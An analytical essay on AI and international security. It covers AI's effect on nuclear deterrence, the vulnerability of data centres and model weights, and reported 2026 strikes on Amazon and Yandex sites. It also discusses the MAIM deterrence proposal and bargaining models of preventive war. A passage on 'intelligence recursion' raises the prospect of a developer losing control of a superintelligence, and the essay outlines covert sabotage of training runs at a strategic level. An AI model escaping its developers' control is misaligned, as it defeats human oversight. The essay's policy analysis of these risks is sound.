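Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher at once, see through every countermeasure, and rely on systems it could never test against the real target. They doubt that a president would order such an attack even if an AI system claimed to know where all of China's weapons were. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they argue that a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would change little, because the remaining 5 percent could still do unacceptable damage.

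That last step depends on D, the retaliation an opponent is unwilling to suffer. In the invented example, 5 percent of 400 warheads is 20, which is more than enough if D is 10 but far too few if D is 80. Missile defences also work best when few warheads survive to be fired. Press notes that almost all nuclear-armed states have refused to assume that a few survivors would be enough for their own forces, and have tried to make retaliation certain. China was for many years the exception. This behaviour is hard to explain if a few survivors are obviously enough. But it shows what states demand for their own safety, and an attacker who might lose several cities may be much easier to deter than they fear.

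Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI also helps those who hide and deceive. The owner of launchers can use a model that recognises them in satellite images to find out which decoys look most convincing. Press replies that detecting faint patterns in noise is what machine learning does best, and that it will improve as it gets more data. Using several types of sensor also favours the searcher, because a decoy must fool all of them. A decoy with a 70 percent chance of fooling each of three independent types fools all three only 34 percent of the time. But deception can deter without succeeding reliably. If ten such decoys accompany each launcher, about a third would fool all three types, leaving the attacker with more than three false targets for every real one. He also could not be sure which real launchers he had already dismissed as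 decoys.

Others expect concealment to fail in the end. The Australian study *Transparent Oceans?* looked ahead to the 2050s, when submarines now under construction will still be in service, and warned in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". It considered broad areas of future science instead of particular devices, so its forecast cannot be tested against today's sensors, and their limits do not easily refute it. Pimpale thinks that a state with a large lead in AI could build, in two to four years, the sensors to locate an opponent's submarines, while new submarines would take at least five to seven years to build, even with AI doing most of the design.

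His forecast compares the attacker's fastest response with one of the defender's slowest. A defender who needs seven years to build a new submarine can change patrol routes, add decoys or put more launchers on the road much sooner. The forecast also requires several technologies to work together at sea, and nobody has shown that they work even separately at the necessary scale. Sanchez's assessment is better supported for the next few years. Neither side has strong evidence about the 2040s, when submarines that states are ordering now will still have to survive.

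Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the dangerous period would come if AI improved faster than nuclear forces could adapt. A rival might not notice when it began, because the United States could start using AI to analyse its existing intelligence without deploying anything new. They expect arms races, riskier postures and shorter decision times even if nobody ever becomes able to disarm an opponent. This fits Horowitz's view that insecure nuclear states will be the most tempted by automation, though he stresses that there is very little evidence yet. China may already have reacted this way to older technologies. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly one reason it moved towards launching its missiles on warning, before any enemy warhead has exploded.

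## How survivable AI capabilities themselves are

A state that uses AI to track a rival's missile launchers needs the AI to keep working during a war. The rival can attack the AI system as well as hide its launchers, and the benefit of an attack depends on which part of the system it destroys. To use a model, a state needs the model's weights, computers to run it, electricity, and links to the people or weapons that use its output. Making a better model also requires a much larger group of computers, a supply of new chips, and skilled staff.

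### What an attack on each part removes

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the hardest part to destroy because they are only a file. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. If the owner keeps 20 copies in different places and an enemy has an independent, even chance of destroying each, the chance of losing them all is about one in a million. Extra copies do not help if a saboteur altered the weights before the owner copied them, just as extra submarines do not help if an enemy has a method that finds them all. The owner would then need an older copy from before the tampering.

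Running the model takes more equipment. Holding two terabytes in memory requires at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. These fit in four eight-processor servers, which a state could hide in a basement but which can do only a limited amount of work at once. If a state runs 10,000 copies of the model on 250,000 processors and loses nine-tenths of the processors, each of the remaining 1,000 copies is as capable as before, but together they do a tenth of the work. That may be enough to plan an operation or search a command network for flaws. But a system that has to examine every new satellite image of a large country might fall behind within minutes and lose track of the launchers it was following.

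An attack on a training site destroys computers and interrupts the model's training. Developers save copies of a model as it trains. If they save one every day and store it elsewhere, they lose at most a day's progress, plus the time they need to find other computers. Hidden sabotage can set them back further. If a saboteur starts corrupting the training on day 30 and nobody notices until day 80, the developers have to return to the copy from day 30 and lose 50 days of work, even if all their computers are intact.

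| Part | What an attack removes | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing, while one good copy survives | Hours to copy the file, or a full training run if the owner loses every copy |
| Data centres that run models | Much of the daily work, and any data stored nowhere else | Days or weeks if other sites have room; over seven months at Amazon's damaged Gulf sites |
| Training site | Progress since the last saved copy, and the capacity to train the next model | Perhaps one to two years for a new site |
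| Chip supply | Growth and replacements, while existing chips keep working | Months or years |
| Power | The output of the whole site, even if its computers are intact | As long as repairs to the plant or grid connection take |
| Staff | Improvements and repairs, while finished models keep running | Probably months to years |
| Models on weapons | Only the copies on the weapons destroyed | As long as new weapons take to build |

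*The times for power, staff and weapons are rough judgements.*

The figure for a new training site follows from an estimate by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years. The figure for chips comes from Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025), who think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for that long.

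Models on board weapons do not need a data centre. According to the SBU, drones that lost their signal in Operation Spiderweb continued under their own software. Destroying the computers that trained such software would leave the drones working but stop improvements to them. That loss would matter more as the war went on, since Russia's jet-powered drones needed only about half a year to outpace most of Ukraine's interceptors.

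### The strikes of 1 March 2026

Iran carried out the first military attack on public cloud data centres, according to the London defence institute RUSI. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with the United States and Israel began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, as quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

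RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* places the strikes before sunrise. But the AWS status entry in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* puts one of the hits at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates. Either the drones arrived hours apart or RUSI misread the time. According to the same entry, the fire department cut power to the whole building, including its generators, so even undamaged servers stopped.

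The strikes interrupted payments, banking and consumer services across the region, and the outages lasted far longer than a normal cloud failure. At the end of April, AWS listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second group of data centres in Bahrain also failed in April, which took the entire Bahrain region offline. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles, but nobody could independently verify the claim, according to Altawell's *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).

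In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three availability zones (AZs) in the Emirates. An availability zone is a group of data centres built to keep working when another zone fails. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). The design assumes that faults occur separately, which does not hold when an enemy targets several zones in the same war. AWS had urged customers to move after the first strikes, and most had done so before April. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

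The Revolutionary Guards told state media that the attacks were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iran might have learned something by watching which services failed. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings, and suggests other motives that would explain the choice of target equally well. Strikes on American technology companies hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, use up scarce air defences, and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

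Nobody has confirmed that any armed force lost an AI capability in the strikes, which hit regional cloud sites that served banks and other businesses. Armed forces also use such clouds. AWS hosts the American Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, and Ukraine runs its Delta battle-management system on a public cloud. But cloud customers can move their work to another country, so a military system can survive the loss of one building if its owner has copied the data and has a working connection to another site. The strikes do show that drones costing perhaps $35,000 each can put large data centres out of action for more than half a year.

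### The attack on Yandex

A Ukrainian attack later in the year came closer to hitting an AI training capability. On 8 October, drones started a fire at a data centre owned by the internet company Yandex in Sasovo, in Russia's Ryazan region. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reported that the site halted all operations. The site held two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop AI, including the most powerful. Yandex had used both to train YandexGPT, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* describes as Russia's leading large language model.

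Yandex has not disclosed what happened to the machines. Tom's Hardware judges from the size of the fire that they probably did not survive. If so, sanctions would make the loss much worse, because Yandex cannot legally buy replacements for their American processors and might have to train future models on Chinese equipment. Existing copies of YandexGPT would still work wherever Yandex had stored them. Ukraine's intended target is also unclear, since the data centre occupies part of a former machine-tool factory whose owner supplies defence firms. More attacks on Yandex followed within days, and on 23 October Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) treated the campaign as a setback for Russian AI.

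### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A year before the Gulf strikes, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers use the vulnerability of data centres to deter each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

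They are worried about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the most likely route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this only sped up research tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Rivals would be in danger if the developer lost control of the superintelligence, or kept control and used it against them.

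MAIM assumes that rivals can see a dangerous project, that they can disable it, and that they would rather do so than be dominated. If all three assumptions hold and everyone knows it, no state gains by starting such a project. The threatened attack would be preventive, since the attacker would act before the feared advantage existed, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

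The attacks form an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is spying on a developer's messages. The second is covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights, making processors fail more often, and degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, followed by missile strikes on the same targets. The highest rung is wider hostilities and threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

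### Can rivals see a dangerous project?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China can watch each other's AI development well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leaves no visible sign. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to interpret, and they have more to watch when work is spread across many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal from it, so closer monitoring can itself cause a confrontation.

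False alarms would be a particular problem because most large AI projects are harmless. In an invented example, a rival has 20 large projects, one of which is dangerous. Intelligence analysts recognise a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 percent of the time. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would lead to sabotage of a harmless project. Demanding stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but the analysts would miss the dangerous project more often.

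Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true but does not answer Arnold's objection, because MAIM, unlike a race, needs good observation to work. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would improve visibility. This argument is stronger, but it still leaves a risky period at the beginning, when states would have to rely on spies alone.

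A state also has to know what it is looking for. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, objects that this point comes very late. AI systems will take over a developer's research gradually before then, and no single step will clearly justify an attack. General models also improve at many things together, and developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. The essay adds that the argument for inspections is circular, because a state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

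If a rival's spies need 30 days to recognise an intelligence recursion, its government needs 14 days to decide on sabotage, and the sabotage takes a week to carry out, the rival needs 51 days in all. That is soon enough if the recursion lasts six months, but too late if it lasts three weeks. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that with inspections, states could agree on earlier red lines if a recursion left too little time to act.

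They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not defined "sufficiently", yet no one has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while an intelligence recursion could look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre.

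### Can they disable it?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that sabotage might not work because a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another one. The developer might also put its computers underground or spread them over many places. MIRI makes a similar point about software. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they have a good chance of noticing sabotage and can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

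The MIRI essay also describes tabletop exercises in which teams played the United States and China. The teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed but did not stop them. The essay acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results depend heavily on players' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

A delay may not be enough to deter. A state that starts a project spends c on it and gains V if it succeeds. If rivals have a probability p of stopping it for good, and stopping it is all they do, the project is worth starting whenever

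(1 − p) × V > c

The threat therefore deters only if p is at least 1 − c/V. In an invented example where the project costs $100 billion and the state's leaders value the prize at $10 trillion, rivals would need at least a 99 percent chance of success. For a given cost, the required probability rises with the value of the prize, which in MAIM is supposed to be control of the world. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project rivals destroy, so it might as well try.

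To deter a state like that, rivals would have to threaten more than the project itself. The MIRI essay concludes that MAIM would have to rely on attacks against other assets, which are much more likely to lead to war. (Fear of wasting a huge investment might still hold back cautious leaders, as the essay concedes.)

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if a state decides to race. That state would have to spend money on protecting its computers instead of on research, and it might avoid the methods its rivals had singled out as most dangerous. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage can slow a rival, but it is a weaker claim than the original one that no power would dare to race. They are more persuasive in arguing that attacks are feasible. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to bury because they give off so much heat.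 Most AI companies have lax security, and tightening it would slow them down in the race.

In the Gulf strikes, a few drones disabled large, well-run data centres for more than half a year, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Most of the customers carried on elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney would expect. Customers who run ordinary software can find spare servers in another country, but a developer who has lost tens of thousands of linked AI processors may not find a comparable group available.

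### Would they rather attack than be dominated?

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether a government would order an attack. Most governments regard training an AI model as a normal business activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. Leaders would have to be very confident that a rival's model would give the rival dominance, when the model might turn out to be only somewhat better than their own. They would also have to accept the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear policy as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

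Stealing model weights would also reduce a rival's need to attack. If China could copy an American model, as Wildeford and Delaney think it very likely could, it would not fall far behind, at least until the next model appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues place theft on one of the lower rungs of their escalation ladder, and they think American companies could not secure themselves against a superpower without crippling their own research. They worry more about a public release, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. Weights are almost impossible to destroy, but this is less frightening to a rival because they are also hard to keep from others.

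Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. They regard sabotage in these circumstances as self-defence. Attitudes to data centres as targets did change in 2026. Iran struck them in March, Russia damaged or destroyed those of at least eight Ukrainian companies from late September, and Ukraine hit Yandex in October. But all three countries were already at war and had been bombing each other's or their neighbours' infrastructure for other reasons, so none of these attacks resembles a decision by one nuclear power to bomb another's data centre in peacetime.

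### If training spreads out

MAIM would be a much weaker deterrent if developers could train a leading model across many small sites. Suppose a project has 60 days of training left, with the work divided equally among k sites. If a rival destroys one site and nobody repairs it, the others need 60 × k/(k − 1) days to finish, a delay of 60/(k − 1) days.

| Number of sites | Delay if one is lost | Sites to destroy for a delay of at least a year |
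|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until the developer finds other computers | 1 |
| 2 | 60 days | 2 |
| 10 | About 7 days | 9 |
| 50 | About 1 day | 43 |

*Assumes that the sites work together without loss of efficiency.*

Hidden sites help the developer even more, because the rival cannot target sites it has not found, however many missiles it has. If a fifth of the computers are hidden and the rival destroys all the rest, training takes 300 days instead of 60. The rival has to launch a very large attack to cause this eight-month delay.

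Training a model across several sites is less efficient than training it at one. In ordinary training, each group of computers works through different examples, then shares its corrections with the others before any of them continues. A model with a trillion parameters requires sending about two terabytes each time, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the computing between exchanges takes ten seconds, the processors spend 94 percent of their time waiting. Letting each site work alone for 500 rounds before sharing reduces the waiting to about 3 percent, but the sites' versions of the model then diverge, and the developer may need more computing to reach the same quality.

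The method works at a modest scale. In an early demonstration in 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents. Training took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each of the trillion fragments of text the model learned from. A one-gigawatt campus with about 700,000 processors, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do that much computing in under four minutes. The demonstration showed that a model can be trained across distant sites, but the project was far too small to threaten a great power.

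In the MAIM debate, Wildeford and Delaney believe that AI development depends less and less on particular buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues, on the other side, observe that most AI computing still takes place in large data centres, and they expect less centralised development only in the far future. A state could also spread its training over ten large campuses rather than thousands of small machines. This would be much easier technically, because the state could lay fast cables between the campuses. The table suggests that losing one campus would then be only a minor setback, although all ten would still be visible to satellites.

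### If it concentrates

Commercial pressure has mostly favored putting processors close together, where they can exchange data quickly and share one large power supply. The biggest project in the Gulf, a planned campus in the Emirates, would use five gigawatts. OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt, but more than a year later no one had signed a lease, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. A state that relied on such a campus for most of its AI training would resemble Yandex, which kept two of its three AI supercomputers in one building.

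Iran's attacks have started to affect these plans. The Emirates are considering a network of data centres across the country instead of the single campus, according to a Reuters report cited in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Officials have also hinted at underground sites. An Oracle executive said the company was reluctant to reveal where all its new Gulf data centres are, in case "bad actors" worked it out (The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026)). Keeping addresses secret probably does little to protect the largest sites, because satellites can find them by their size and heat. Despite the attacks, construction worth more than $100 billion has generally continued across the region.

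Burying a large campus would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate the total cost at several hundred billion dollars and add that the owner could hardly enlarge the site later if it needed ten times as many chips. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. A buried site would still need power and people from outside, so saboteurs would still have some ways in even if the site were safe from missiles.

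### Easy targets and indestructible ones

A capability that is both valuable and easy to destroy invites attack, because the attacker gains a large advantage with little effort. Wohlstetter's crowded bomber bases had the same fault. But a Soviet strike on the bombers would have destroyed the means of retaliation, whereas the missiles and hackers that could retaliate for a strike on a data centre are located elsewhere. If China wrecked an American data centre, the United States could still wreck a Chinese one, so striking first would not save China's own project. Two states with similar data centres may therefore deter each other quite well.

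That restraint disappears if only one side has much to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Losing its own data centres would matter little to such a state, so something else would have to deter it, most likely the fear of a wider war.

An indestructible project creates the opposite problem. If a rival could not stop training, its threats of sabotage would give the developer no reason to hold back. The rival could only try to catch up, threaten something other than the project, or start a larger war. McNamara could welcome invulnerable Soviet missiles because they were useful mainly for retaliation, but an invulnerable project to gain dominance would threaten the United States even without an American attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare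 fortified data centres to missile defences and want states to agree not to build them.

A mixed arrangement might be more stable than either extreme. States could protect their finished models and enough computers to run them in a war, leaving only the very large training sites exposed. Neither side could then eliminate the other's existing military AI, but each could interrupt an attempt to build far more powerful AI. However, the same processors can train models and run them, so a state that protected enough of them for wartime use might also have enough to continue training. For the same reason, a rival that bombed a large campus to stop a training project could also cut off hospitals, banks and command systems. Inspections could help separate training from running models, if the owner allowed them.

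The most dangerous time may be when an exposed project is becoming a protected one, because a rival that waits will lose its chance to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a decision to harden a project, after warnings and refused negotiations, as confirmation of hostile intent. But in 2026 states had ordinary reasons to protect their computers. Ukraine has been moving some of its digital infrastructure underground because Russia keeps bombing it. If the Emirates break up their campus to protect it from Iranian drones, they will also make it harder for China to sabotage, even if they don't intend to.

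## Why a sudden shift can tempt a state to strike first

A state that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now, even when both sides know that war will leave them less to share. Political scientists call the cause a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to believe it, but no court can hold the rising state to its word. An attack made for this reason is a preventive attack. (A pre-emptive attack answers an attack that seems about to begin.)

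The reasoning starts from the question of why states fight at all, which *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) examines. War is risky and destructive, so under very broad conditions some settlement should exist that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the stronger state and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.63 and 0.73 leaves neither worse off than war would.

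One explanation for war is that each state hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that this explains some wars poorly. Britain understood Hitler's aims better after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, and that made it less willing to satisfy him. Powell therefore studies states that know each other's strength perfectly, and finds that they can still end up at war if power shifts far and fast enough.

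By Powell's argument, states could reach a bargain even over a prize that only one of them can hold, as dominance through AI may seem to be. The two states above could draw lots, with a 70 percent chance of winning for the stronger one. The draw would be worth 0.7 to the stronger state and 0.3 to the weaker, more than either expects from war. But the loser could reject the result and fight anyway, so this is a commitment problem too.

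### A two-period case

The simplest version has two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and a war later with probability p − Δ. A war now destroys a share d of each prize, and a war later destroys the same share of the second prize.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2p(1 − d). If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole prize. In the second period, the rising state needs to offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is (p − Δ)(1 − d). The declining state therefore attacks if

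2p(1 − d) > 1 + (p − Δ)(1 − d)

which simplifies to

(p + Δ)(1 − d) > 1

The left side is the smallest share of the first prize that would persuade the declining state to wait. If it is above one, the rising state cannot offer enough.

| Share destroyed (d) | Shift (Δ) | Share of first prize needed | Value of attacking now | Value of the best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.18 | War |
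| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.36 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.10 | Peace |

*The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7. All numbers are invented.*

In the case that ends in war, both sides would do better under a different division. The declining state could take the whole first prize and 0.36 of the second, for a total of 1.36 instead of the 1.26 it can expect from war. The rising state would keep 0.64 instead of 0.54. But once the second period arrives, the declining state could get only 0.18 by fighting, so the rising state would cut its share from 0.36 to 0.18. The declining state expects this cut, which would leave it with a total of only 1.18, so it attacks.

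The amount war destroys matters as much as the size of the shift. With a shift of 0.5, this state attacks only if war destroys less than a sixth of the prize. The result also depends on who makes the second offer. If the declining state made it, it could keep everything its rival could not gain by fighting, and it would attack only if the left side were above 1 + d. The example that ended in war would then end in peace, because 1.08 is less than 1.10.

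### The same shift in smaller steps

Two periods can understate the danger, because one good year is poor compensation for decades of weakness. In Powell's longer model the periods continue indefinitely, and the declining state makes every offer. If the states value the future almost as much as the present, it attacks when a single period brings a shift large enough that

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state loses by fighting one period later, and the right side is what war destroys. With d at 0.1, a shift of just over 0.11 is enough, compared with 0.41 in the two-period case. With d at 0.5, no shift is enough, because Δ would have to be greater than one.

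Powell derives this from a more general condition. War follows if the shift in one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. Whether war follows therefore depends on the shift in each period, not the total. The table shows a total shift of 0.5 spread over different lengths of time.

| Periods | Shift in each period | Loss from waiting one period | Share that war destroys | Result |
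|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | War |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.1 | War |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.1 | War |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | Peace possible |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.1 | Peace possible |

When power shifts in small steps, the declining state can accept a concession now and still fight later from almost the same position. Its threat remains credible, so the rising state has a reason to keep making concessions. After one large step, the declining state can no longer make a credible threat, and the rising state loses that reason.

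It seems best to read a period as the time two states need to agree on new terms and carry them out. A shift that takes several years can then still be too fast for bargaining, since great powers often need that long to negotiate anything important.

### Crises and the cost of staying armed

Powell argues that the advantage of striking first in a crisis works in the same way. Suppose two equal states each have a 0.6 chance of winning if they attack first and a 0.4 chance if the other does. A state that lets its rival attack first then suddenly loses power. With d at 0.1, each state can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from attacking first, and no division of the prize gives both of them 0.54. If attacking first gave only a 0.55 chance of winning, each could expect 0.495, and an even split would satisfy both.

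A fall in survivability can damage crisis stability. A state whose missiles are becoming easier to find may attack because it expects to be worse off next year, or because it expects to be worse off within the hour. A slower shift would ease the first fear, but the second needs a different remedy because the missiles are already exposed.

Powell also describes how a state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose two equal states each receive half the prize and spend 0.04 of the prize on weapons every year. Peace is worth 0.46 a year to each. If the winner of a war would no longer need those weapons, and d is 0.1, war is worth 0.45, so both prefer peace. Now suppose cheaper attacking weapons force each side to spend 0.08 on defence. Peace is then worth 0.42, which is less than war. A sudden rise in the cost-exchange ratio could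 therefore create a reason to attack even if neither side's chance of winning had changed. A cheaper defence would have the opposite effect.

### Hidden and imagined programmes

Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that governments choose to start, rather than from something that happens to states, such as uneven economic growth. If a rival can see that choice perfectly, the two sides stay at peace, because a government will not start a programme that it expects to provoke an attack. If the rival cannot see it, the government may hope to finish the programme before the rival finds out. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

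A shift that nobody foresees does not provoke an attack. In the two-period example, a state that expects no decline will settle for 0.63 of the first prize, and will discover its mistake when it can no longer fight on good terms. Suspicion is more dangerous. Suppose the declining state thinks there is a probability q that its rival is secretly preparing a permanent shift of 0.5. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the longer model implies an attack when

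q × 0.5 × 0.9 > 0.1

or when q is above about 22 percent. If states acted whenever they put the chance at 25 percent, and their estimates were accurate, three attacks in four would hit a rival that had no such programme. If war destroyed only a twentieth of the prize, a suspicion of 11 percent would be enough. An attack that is cheap for the attacker therefore needs less evidence to justify it, and will more often be a mistake.

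The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of suspected weapons programmes. Its inspectors later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme.

AI progress inside data centres could make such mistakes more common, because it is so hard to see from outside. A state would not launch a preventive attack over a breakthrough it did not know about. But once governments believe that secret breakthroughs are possible, they can suspect any large data centre of producing one, and its owner cannot easily prove otherwise. The threat of attack also becomes a much weaker deterrent, since a government will not fear punishment for work that nobody can detect.

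Pruet and colleagues propose estimating how long each state would need to put its computers to a national purpose after deciding to do so. This would help a little, because a rival that knew the change would take months could wait for evidence of the decision before acting.

AI also blurs the distinction between economic growth and military investment. A government that cancels a missile programme loses only the missiles, but much of the AI work that might produce a military breakthrough also produces goods, services and medicines. Only a very strong threat of preventive attack could persuade a state to give these up, even if its rival could see everything it was doing.

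### A leading and a lagging state

Pruet and colleagues use two imaginary states to describe the problem. One leads in AI capabilities that bring strategic advantage, and can either race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly level. The other is permanently behind, and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI's benefits appear gradually, the lagging state loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage, waiting may hurt it more than a war would. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, because AI benefits it in ways unrelated to defence.

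Suppose the lagging state would win a war with probability 0.45 now and 0.05 after the leader's breakthrough, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. In the two-period model above, the lagging state would settle for about 77 percent of the first period's prize, so the leader could avoid a war by conceding that much for one period. If the loss is permanent, the longer model predicts an attack, because the 0.4 fall in the probability of winning, multiplied by the 0.9 of the prize that survives a war, is 0.36, well above the 0.1 that war destroys. If the same fall took eight equal steps, the loss from each would be 0.045, which is below 0.1, and the two states could remain at peace.

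The result therefore depends on whether an AI lead lasts. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They consider such a war especially plausible if the leader will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. But they question whether winning the race would make complete domination possible.

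The same two philosophers and a colleague have since developed the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They hold that a state in an AI race may lose it, cause a war, or build a system no human can control. On the danger of war, they stress that nobody can count AI capabilities as analysts count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore disagree about which of them is ahead. A state might also not know that its rival has already broken into its networks, and both sides might then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

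Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would start a preventive war over AI. They share Wildeford and Delaney's doubts that a government would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, and add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They still think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

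The Cuban comparison supports a narrower point than they draw from it. President Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war, but he considered an air strike on the missiles and chose a naval blockade instead. The crisis ended in a bargain in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

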